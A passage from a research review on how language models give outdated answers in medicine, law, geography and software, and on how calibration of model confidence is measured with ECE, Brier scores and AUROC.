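Comparing models with different cutoffs partly addresses this problem. Suppose a prime minister took office in November 2022. The answer to a question about who held the office in 2024 has drifted for Llama-2, because the change came after its cutoff of September 2022, but not for Mistral-7B, whose cutoff was September 2023. For 12 such pairs of models, the researchers asked both models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The probability that the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher drift score was 0.975–0.998.

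The questions were identical, so their wording alone cannot explain the difference. However, each model had its own probe, trained on that model's labels, so the probes differed as well as the models. The comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen-2.5 also used 985 questions, but the researchers had set aside only a fifth of the facts, or about 700 questions, for testing. The probes had therefore presumably trained on some of the facts in this comparison, which would make the result look better than it should.

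A further check compared anachronisms with what Elbadry and colleagues call stale recall. The model names a former holder in both cases, but the fact has drifted only in stale recall. All six probes gave anachronisms negative average scores and stale recall positive average scores, so the probes were not merely detecting the names of former holders.

### Can doubt reveal a stale answer?

Many methods for detecting hallucinations look for signs of doubt, such as high entropy (the model spreads its probability over many possible next words) or disagreement in meaning between several sampled answers to the same question. Others use probes trained to recognise correct answers. When Elbadry and colleagues tested whether such methods could distinguish drifted facts from unchanged ones, the average AUROCs were only 0.49–0.57, where 0.5 is chance level. One classifier designed to detect correctness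 scored 0.53, but a classifier of the same design reached 0.82 when trained on drift labels.

The probes' weights suggest why. They define directions in activation space, and the drift direction was almost at right angles to those for correctness and uncertainty. Removing those other directions from the activations changed the AUROC for drift by at most 0.001. The models also seemed to make little use of the drift direction. Removing it changed none of the 300 Llama-2 answers that the researchers checked, and about 9% of those from Mistral.

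Elbadry and colleagues conclude that methods based on doubt or correctness cannot detect drift. On their account, a model's confidence depends on how strongly it recalls an answer. It recalls an outdated answer the same way as a current one, and events after the training cutoff cannot weaken that recall. Asking again does not help, because the model repeats the same outdated answer.

The part about memory is convincing, but the low AUROCs are weaker evidence than they appear. They measure how well a method separates drifted facts from unchanged ones, whereas a user wants to separate wrong answers from right ones. By the study's counts, only 8–24% of these small models' classified answers about unchanged facts were correct. A perfect error detector, which flags every wrong answer and no right ones, would therefore flag 76–92% of those answers as well as all the outdated ones. If the same proportions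 held in the test questions, its AUROC for drift would be only 0.54–0.62. A method could score close to chance on this test and still be good at warning users about wrong answers.

A model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, can reveal some stale answers, but far from all. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulations, so the models were less certain when they gave an outdated name than when they were correct. But the overlap was large. With a warning threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, 55% of stale answers passed without a warning, ranging from 37% for Llama-3.1 to 72% for Qwen-2.5. The models also gave 31% of stale answers with more confidence than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if stale and correct answers had the same spread of confidence.

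These figures cover only names that were already out of date at the cutoff, like Tuchel. Answers like Wolf may be harder to catch, because nothing in the training data contradicted them.

Invented answers also had clearly higher entropy on average than stale ones, which counts against part of the proposed explanation. Elbadry and colleagues found that the layers contributed to both kinds of answer in very similar patterns, and argue that the two therefore cannot be told apart by confidence.

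A model trained on both the old and new versions of a fact may not show detectable doubt about which is right. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to find such conflicts from the question alone, and its AUROC was only 0.47–0.66, where 0.5 is chance. At the lowest threshold they tried, it caught 3–23% of conflicts. Conflicts were rare in their data (2–7% of the test questions), so the probe had few examples to learn from.

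Nobody knows how far these results apply to today's leading models. Elbadry and colleagues tested six small models, all from before 2025, and limited their answers to 25 tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room for reasoning. A larger model with time to reason could compare today's date with its training cutoff, factor in how often clubs change coaches, and warn that its answer may be out of date, even if its training data didn't include the new coach and it was fully confident in the old one.

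The same reasoning could help in medicine and law, which neither study tested, but the model would need information about how often a particular guideline or statute changes. Judging which parts of an answer to distrust would also be harder, because a revision may change only one threshold in a document.

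## How often models give superseded answers in medicine, law and software

To measure how often models give superseded answers, researchers need questions for which they know both the current answer and the one it replaced. Medicine, law and software have dated records of their changes in the form of successive guidelines, amended statutes and numbered releases. In tests based on these records, superseded answers made up anywhere from under 10% to 100% of a model's replies, and much of that spread comes from how the questions were asked.

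### Successive medical guidelines

Guan and colleagues built TempoMed-Bench from 23,195 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical research. A language model linked each guideline to earlier editions from the same organisation, picked out recommendations that had changed, and wrote a patient case about each one. A second model checked the changes. This produced 721 multiple-choice questions, each of which names the guideline and its year so it is clear which edition applies. The researchers asked every question three times, with the options in different orders.

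The table shows how four models answered. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, the other two from 2024.

| Model | Current edition | Outdated edition | Neither edition | "I don't know" | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |

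When GPT-5 answered wrongly, it chose the outdated recommendation 84% of the time, although the other two wrong options came from neither edition. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the share was 64%. The multiple-choice format may explain part of this, because the outdated option was once real advice and may look the most plausible of the three even to a model that never learned either edition.

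GPT-4o gave half as many outdated answers as GPT-5, mainly because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. It also gave far fewer current answers. Of the recommendations it did pick, 14% were outdated, compared with 17% for GPT-5.

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older edition, which made the outdated option the correct one. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that models may lose historical knowledge during training. The questions may also have contributed, because the model that wrote them had instructions to make the answer inferable from the patient case. The case stayed the same when the year changed, so it may still have pointed to the newer recommendation.

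Another test measured whether models agreed with a recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model should switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5 did so in under 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no recognisable pattern. This standard is demanding because each case requires 54 separate answers. The published percentages also correspond to only 55 cases.

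Search tools helped less than one might expect. The researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 two sets of biomedical tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. On questions about the newer edition, accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +5.6 percentage points. The largest gain, 14.1 points, came on questions about the older edition, where ToolUniverse raised GPT-5 from 37.7% to 51.9%. (GPT-5's starting score on the newer edition is 79.7% in this comparison, not 70.7%. Leaving out its invalid and "I don't know" replies would give about that figure.)

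Guan and colleagues describe a failure in which the model had found the right guideline, but a general web search had added conflicting documents. A medical search can easily return several editions of a guideline, and articles about each, so the model still has to work out which edition applies. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a related finding that outdated documents can make a model abandon a correct answer.

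### How much the cutoff explains

Accuracy on TempoMed-Bench declines gradually for newer guidelines, starting with those published years before the training cutoff. The cutoff is therefore probably not the main cause of outdated answers, since a model would then do about equally well on all guidelines published before it and much worse on later ones. Guan and colleagues suggest that other documents cite well-established guidelines more often, so models learn them better.

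The test may also miss a modest drop at the cutoff. Its questions cover guidelines from 19 years, with an average of 38 questions a year, so the yearly figures are imprecise. A model can also sometimes infer a recommendation it has never seen, because the clinical trials behind a guideline usually appear before the guideline.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found a similar decline with a different kind of source. Cochrane, an international research organisation, publishes reviews that pool the evidence on a medical question, and it updates many of them. The researchers turned 16,501 of these reviews into a question set called MedRevQA. They asked eight models, released between 2023 and January 2025, whether the evidence supported a treatment or claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Average scores on reviews from every year after 2016 were lower than on those from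 any earlier year. The models' 2023 training cutoffs could explain a drop in 2023 and 2024, but not one that began in 2017.

The training text of one of the models, OLMo 2, is public, so Vladika and colleagues counted how often each review's title appeared in it. The average count fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest, which supports the explanation that Guan and colleagues could only propose.

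The researchers also made a smaller set, MedChangeQA, from the 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little. Models gave the superseded verdict 32–41% of the time, but guessing among the three verdicts would produce it 33% of the time. Their scores against the current verdicts were also close to chance. The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge, because many referred to reviews at least a decade old.

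*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, by contrast, attributes differences in models' accuracy to how recent their training data was, and not to model size alone. The study used 363 automatically generated questions about what changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guidelines. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, whose cutoffs came before the newer version, did much worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, which all scored over 90%. But the two weaker models were also older and less capable in general, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the cutoff from that of other improvements.

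COVID-19 treatment also received unusual attention from doctors, journalists and governments, so a change in 2023 probably entered the training text many times within months. That may be why GPT-5 scored over 90% on these questions but 71% on TempoMed-Bench, where most guidelines attract far less attention. The findings are compatible if the cutoff limits what a model can learn and the amount written before that date determines how much of it the model does learn.

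When advice has changed recently, a model's training cutoff can still determine whether its answer is out of date. In 2024 the European Association of Urology advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with urothelial cancer, which affects the bladder and urinary tract. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the association removed this advice in 2025, after the drug's US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. A model trained only on text from before the withdrawal could not have learned of the change from its training data.

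The drift study by Wu and colleagues has less bearing on the cutoff, because its "outdated" advice did not come from real guidelines. The researchers took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines current in February 2025, created contradictory versions of them, and placed both in a total of 4,290 patient scenarios. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the contradictory ones. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the contradictory ones but also many of the current ones.

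### Amended statutes and overruled cases

Amendments to statutes take effect on exact dates, which makes an outdated answer easier to identify. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested two 2025 models on 115 questions about German provisions that had changed after 1 November 2024, which they took as the models' cutoff. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a handwritten signature on 1 January 2025. The questions covered six statutes, including the Income Tax Act and the general tax code, but the published results don't separate them by statute.

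Without the text of the law, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. A model that consistently applied the old rule would do worse than guessing, because the researchers kept only questions where the amendment changed the result. ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version of the law in 14% of its answers, and its reasoning was fully correct in none of them. When the researchers supplied provisions in force on the relevant date, both models reached the right outcome 83–87% of the time, so they could usually apply the new rules once they had the text.

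The prompt instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to reply with a set sentence if the information was insufficient. The memory test provided no legal texts, yet ChatGPT-5.1 never used that sentence, while Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times.

Lawyers often need superseded law too, because courts usually judge events under the rules in force when they happened. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a benchmark on French tax law, the correct standard corporate rate is 33⅓% for financial years starting from January 2018 and 25% for 2024. Prior and colleagues wrote 113 German questions of this kind. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge, which was unlawful until August of that year. ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome on 50% of these questions from memory, DeepSeek V3.2 on 37% and Claude Opus 4.5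 on 35%.

Models can be far worse at this when they have to work out which statute applies. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Chinese court judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply the older ones to many earlier events. The researchers gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, then scored how well the provisions and versions it chose matched those the court cited. All nine scored above 70% when the Civil Code applied and below 25% when an older statute did. On the older cases, GPT-5.4 scored 24% at its high reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 never scored above 3% at any setting.

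The models gave wrong answers mainly for reasons other than missing knowledge. They correctly identified whether a provision came from the Civil Code or an older statute 88–100% of the time, and correctly answered over 80% of questions about which law applies when. A short hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the older cases from at most 15% to about 50%.

A court can also overrule an earlier decision, which stays in print but is no longer binding. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five 2025 models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. Each model received the text of the later decision and had to say whether that decision overruled the earlier case, so the test measured reading rather than recall. GPT-5 correctly answered yes 75%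 of the time, wrongly answered no in 55 cases and answered "unknown" in only 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time and answered "unknown" in 131 cases. A lawyer who supplies the right document can still get an answer that treats overruled law as valid.

### Vietnam's administrative reform

Vietnam's 2025 reform changed most addresses, and Phan and Nguyen used the places it left unchanged as controls. If a model is wrong about changed places but right about unchanged ones, the likely reason is the reform rather than a general ignorance of Vietnamese geography. Seven small models with no knowledge of the reform correctly answered 73–91% of questions about wards (the smallest administrative units) whose name and province had stayed the same. Where both had changed, the models were right at most 1% of the time, and 88–95% of their answers were the old ones. The scores for unchanged wards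 overstate the models' knowledge, because each of those questions contains the ward's name and a model can often score by repeating it.

Adding a date to the question helped many models give the new province. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 then overcorrected, also moving unchanged wards, which served as controls, into neighbouring provinces. Their accuracy on those wards fell by about 20 percentage points.

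Many of the outdated answers were to questions that used old addresses, so the addresses themselves might have prompted them. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their new names, without mentioning the abolished districts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85–93% of answers, so the wording was largely responsible for their outdated answers. A DeepSeek model still gave only the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

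Some models were more accurate about the reform's changes to provinces than about its changes to wards. GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 could name the successor of each of the 29 provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. But even when the question mentioned the reform, GPT-6 gave the correct new ward only 40% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 65%.

Models tended to give the old version of the law in Vietnam and the new version in China. Hossain and colleagues proposed that models favour older facts because the training text repeats them more often, and repetition could explain both results. China's Civil Code had been in force for several years when the models were trained, and lawyers had written about it at length, whereas the Vietnamese reform was recent.

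### Deprecated functions and library versions

Programmers build software using libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions. When developers improve a library, they mark some functions as deprecated to tell programmers to stop using them, because a future version may remove them. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which models used deprecated functions at rates of 25–38% across eight Python libraries. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a rate of 37.4% for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, so these figures are better evidence about older models than about current ones.

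The cause probably persists, because old code stays in use. The same 2025 paper cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of the deprecated functions in their code. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that training data can therefore contain both old and new usage, much as medical training text contains several editions of a guideline.

However, the newest function is sometimes the wrong one, because many programs run on an older version of a library and their code has to match that version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) includes a task that requires a mathematical function. Recent versions of the library PyTorch provide it, but programmers using an older version have to take it from another library, SciPy. A commercial coding assistant failed the task even though it could search the web.

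*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites a test of 116 Python problems that each specified a library version. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 39.9% of them with ten attempts at each. *When LLMs Lag Behind* cites success rates of 48–51% for leading models on similar tasks. A model can also fail these tasks by using a function that is too new for the stated version, or for reasons unrelated to versions, so the percentages do not measure stale recall alone.

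Stale answers are easier to catch in software than in medicine or law. A call to a function that no longer exists fails when the program runs, and a call to a deprecated one often triggers a warning. An agent that runs its own code can see both and correct the mistake. An outdated guideline triggers no error or warning. Elbadry and colleagues also found that a model's uncertainty does not reliably show which of its answers are stale.

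### From test scores to everyday error rates

Many of these tests consist only of questions whose answers have changed. Most questions that lawyers and doctors ask concern rules that have not changed since the model's cutoff, so superseded answers should be much rarer in ordinary use. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) found in *NitiBench+* that 2.3% of the citations in one part of their Thai law benchmark, based on the statutes of 2024, were out of date two years later. If the same share of questions were affected and a model gave the old answer to 60% of them, about 1.4% of all its answers would be superseded.

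The risk is greater for anyone who works from older documents. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51% cite law that has since changed. But many amendments don't change the answer. The researchers gave 13 models either the text in force when the court decided or the current text, and marked the answers out of 10. Models given the current text scored 0.45 points lower where the rule had changed, but no lower where only the wording had. Counting amendments therefore overstates how many wrong answers they cause.

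The format of a test can also affect the results. A list of answers that includes the outdated one may suggest it to a model that would not have produced it unprompted. But the list also includes the current answer, which can hide outdated knowledge, as in the work by Nakshatri and colleagues. So the 15% for GPT-5 could be higher or lower than the rate a doctor would see after typing an ordinary question, particularly as TempoMed-Bench also names the year.

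Questions written by language models are another source of error. Legal experts accepted only 312 of the 697 questions that a model wrote for Prior and colleagues. They rejected the rest mainly because the amendment was purely editorial, the outcome was the same under both versions, the question combined several issues or the answer contained legal mistakes. A language model, not a doctor, checked the changes extracted for TempoMed-Bench, so some of the answers the benchmark counts as outdated may be defensible. Vladika and colleagues had annotators, one of them a physician, check 100 of the MedRevQA questions, and 92% had the right verdict. The annotators then checked and corrected all 512 verdicts in MedChangeQA by hand.

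Answer keys also go out of date. *PoliLegalLM* (2026) describes this problem in LawBench, a test of Chinese law compiled before September 2023. Some of LawBench's "correct" answers no longer match the law, so a model with newer knowledge can lose points for being right. *PoliLegalLM* adds "as of September 2023" to the questions to make the scoring fair. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that graded whether a model had used the right version of the law.

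Most of the models in these studies are also older than those in use in late 2026. ViAdminShift is the main exception, and its results for 13 Claude models show some progress. The four oldest did not know about the reform. The nine newer ones did, but when asked a plain question about an old address, seven of them gave the new province alone in at most 10% of answers. The other two, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did so about half the time. This strict score leaves out some helpful answers. Fable 5.1 scored 2%, but in 70% of its answers it named the old province and then added that it had changed.

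## Calibration: what it means for confidence to match accuracy

Wrong answers do less harm if the model's confidence shows the user which ones to check. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are right, and 60% of its answers at 60%. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues write the condition as

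P(Y = 1 | f = p) = p

for every confidence level p that occurs. Here f is the confidence, and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The condition applies to a collection of answers. One wrong answer at 80% confidence proves nothing, because a calibrated model gets one in five of those wrong.

### Accuracy, discrimination and honesty

A calibrated model can still often be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone find the 30% of answers that are wrong.

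This model lacks discrimination, the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence figures. Suppose another model gives 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones, and half its answers are wrong. A user who knew the pattern could discard every answer below 99%. But the model is badly overconfident, and a user who takes its figures at face value will trust every answer.

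Honesty is about whether a model reports the confidence it has. A model that strongly recalls the 2018 Korean obesity guideline and gives 95% confidence in lorcaserin may be reporting honestly, although the answer is out of date. A model that says 70% whatever its internal state may be calibrated without being honest. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for honesty in this sense, and scores an answer of L sentences as

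F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|

For each sentence s, dec(s) is how decisive it sounds to a reader and conf(s) is the model's internal confidence in it. The score is 1 when the two match perfectly and about 0.5 when the model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. The score does not depend on whether the sentences are true.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then score low just because they are long. A common correction is to use the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

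Confidence measured from token probabilities also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small open models and measured each answer's token probabilities after different prompts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), first groups the answers by meaning, so that "three months" and "twelve weeks" count as the same answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method takes more compute than the others because the model has to produce several full answers to each question. It can also miss wrong answers that the model recalls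 from outdated training data.

A third source is a probe on the model's activations, like those for drifted facts but trained to predict whether an answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction in activation space that predicts accuracy is almost perpendicular to the one for stated confidence. It concludes that a model's activations contain information about when it is likely to be wrong, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect this.

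That conclusion may go too far, because a probe can also succeed by detecting which questions are hard. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests of factual recall, the probe, at the first layer where it worked, did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question.

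Finally, a model can state its confidence as a number ("80% sure") or in words ("probably"). This works with any model, although the figure can change a lot with the wording of the request.

Chatbot users normally see only the text, including any stated confidence, hedges and refusals. They can roughly check whether a model's answers agree by asking again in a new chat. Programmers using a model through its developer's API sometimes also receive token probabilities, but this is becoming less common. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google provided them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic has never provided them for Claude. Probes need the model's activations, which the developers of the leading closed models do not release. A doctor or lawyer therefore mostly has to rely on the confidence expressed in the model's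 answers.

### Four measures and a worked example

For n answers, let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- Overconfidence = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ). A negative result means underconfidence.
- ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups b with similar confidence. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers n_b in the group.
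- Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)². This is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better.
- AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong). Here it compares a randomly chosen right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, and ties count half. It measures discrimination.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, and gives another ten at 60% confidence and gets six right. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65%, so its overconfidence is 0.10. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.10.

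For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 + 0.96 + 1.44 = 4.90, and dividing by the 20 answers gives a score of 0.245.

AUROC compares each of the 13 right answers with each of the 7 wrong ones, giving 91 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 28 pairs, and the two are equal in 45, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (28 + 22.5)/91, or about 0.55, barely better than chance (0.5).

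The table compares this model with two others that give the same 20 answers. One gives 65% confidence for every answer. The other matches this model except that it gives 70% confidence where this model gives 90%.

| Confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% or 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

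The model that always gives 65% confidence scores better than the first model on every measure except AUROC, but users can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Someone with time to check ten of the first model's answers would find four errors by choosing those given 60% confidence, compared with 3.5 on average by choosing at random.

A standard formula, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, explains the Brier scores:

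Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each group differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), here 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. For the first model, the sum is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. The constant model has no calibration error and no resolution, so only the uncertainty remains. The third model has the same small resolution as the first but no calibration error, so it has the best score.

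### What each number leaves out

ECE can make an uninformative confidence signal look good in practice too. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which their small Qwen2.5 models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. But after calibration, stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147, against 0.171 for stated confidence).

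AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks answers, so it can miss poor calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and a model's stated confidence ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the ECE of stated confidence was about twice as high, at 0.093 against 0.044 for the probe. Either signal could help someone choose which forecasts to check first, but the probe would be better for deciding whether a 90% forecast was safe enough to act on.

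The Brier score reflects both qualities and also rewards honest reporting of confidence. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model gives confidence p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence makes it worse. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure for this reason.

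However, the second term depends on the questions as well as the model, so Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare. Someone who guesses at random among four options and gives 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875, which is better than any model in the table, despite being right only a quarter of the time.

Another problem with ECE is that it depends on how the researcher groups the answers. If nine of the ten answers at 60% had been right in the worked example, the gaps would be 0.30 at 60% and 0.20 at 90%, and the ECE would be 0.25. Putting all 20 answers into one group for confidence above 50% would cut it to 0.05, because overconfidence at 90% would largely cancel underconfidence at 60%. On the 842 questions, the probe that Ghosh and colleagues tested had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 groups and 0.034 with ten. Stated confidence looked clearly better than the probe with 15 groups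 and about equal with ten.

Pavlovic (2025) explains in *Understanding Model Calibration* that narrower groups reduce this cancelling but leave fewer answers in each group. Chance then has a larger effect. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence will get exactly nine right only about 39% of the time, and seven or fewer about 7% of the time. The worked example is therefore far too small to prove that a real model is overconfident.

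Using stated confidence makes answers harder to group because models tend to give the same few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100* (2026), Dai and Wang found that each model's three most common figures made up 78–92% of its ratings, which leaves many groups almost empty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues added an eleventh group to the usual ten for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. No choice of groups fully solves the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate the exact calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

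### How an average hides an overconfident field

Calibration errors can also cancel between subjects. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 200 answers, half about the side effects of common drugs and half about tax deadlines. It gets 95 of the drug questions right and 65 of the tax questions. Overall, 160 of the 200 answers (80%) are right, so both overconfidence and ECE are zero. But an accountant who asks only about tax gets a wrong answer 35% of the time, when the model's confidence implied 20%. A doctor who asks only about drugs will waste time checking answers that are nearly always right.

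Detommaso and colleagues make the same point with American state capitals and citations for mathematical theorems. They propose multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy both overall and within each listed group. The groups can overlap, so a question can count as both mathematical and high-school level. Their method starts from an existing confidence score, finds the group and confidence level where correcting the score would help most, adjusts it there and repeats. It needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

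Calibrating each field separately may still not be enough. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) calibrated confidence scores for the small model Qwen3-8B by topic. Computer security answers with scores of 70–80% seemed well calibrated, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% when it didn't, though average confidence was about 76% in both cases. Calibrating by features of the reasoning as well as by topic reduced the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% across four benchmarks.

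Researchers do not always know in advance which groups to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) developed a method, described in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, that searches for clusters of similar questions on which a model is overconfident or underconfident. They often found such clusters across twelve models and four benchmarks, but some models were miscalibrated by about the same amount on every kind of question. A good overall ECE is therefore weak evidence about any one specialised field, particularly one that makes up a small part of the test.

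### Long answers with many claims

All these measures need one confidence figure and one verdict of right or wrong per answer. A full reply to the doctor in Seoul might contain several drug names, doses and BMI thresholds, plus a stopping rule. A single figure cannot show which of these is doubtful, and neither verdict fits a reply with one wrong dose and nineteen correct statements.

Even a sensible confidence figure is ambiguous when a reply makes several claims, because it could apply to each claim or to the whole reply. If a reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A stated confidence of 95% would be calibrated for each claim but far too high for the reply as a whole.

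The usual solution is to split the reply into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and give each claim its own verdict and confidence. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) did this for models from 2024 and earlier, using GPT-4o to split the replies and check the claims against Wikipedia and Google Search. Calibration was generally worse for single claims than for whole replies. This is partly expected, because the study scored a whole reply by its share of correct claims, so errors in opposite directions could cancel.

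Researchers can estimate confidence in a claim by generating more replies and counting how many support it. The result depends heavily on how they treat replies that don't mention the claim. For biographies by Llama-3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) was 10% when they counted those replies against the claim and 37% when they excluded them. Excluding them presumably gives high confidence to an invented detail that appears once and that no other reply contradicts.

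A model can also learn to produce confidence figures itself. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a small model to list its claims with a confidence for each, so that software can drop the doubtful ones before the model writes its final reply. In biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 46% to 66%, but calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 0.12 to 0.19.

*DECK* (2026) lists two difficulties with splitting replies into claims: matching a claim with its paraphrases in other replies, and deciding which words' probabilities represent the claim. Claims can also have more than two possible verdicts. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a language model label each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and counts only supported claims as correct. Unless researchers weight the claims, a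 wrong dose counts the same as a wrong publication year.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) instead defines calibration by the decisions readers make after reading a reply. This definition suits specialist advice, where the reader's decision matters most, such as which drug a doctor prescribes. But to apply it, researchers have to work out which questions readers will use the reply to answer.

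Checking claims one by one also misses omissions. A reply can consist entirely of correct, well-calibrated claims and still leave out that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. Liu and Wang therefore also compared replies with reference lists of the facts a good answer should contain.

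## Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

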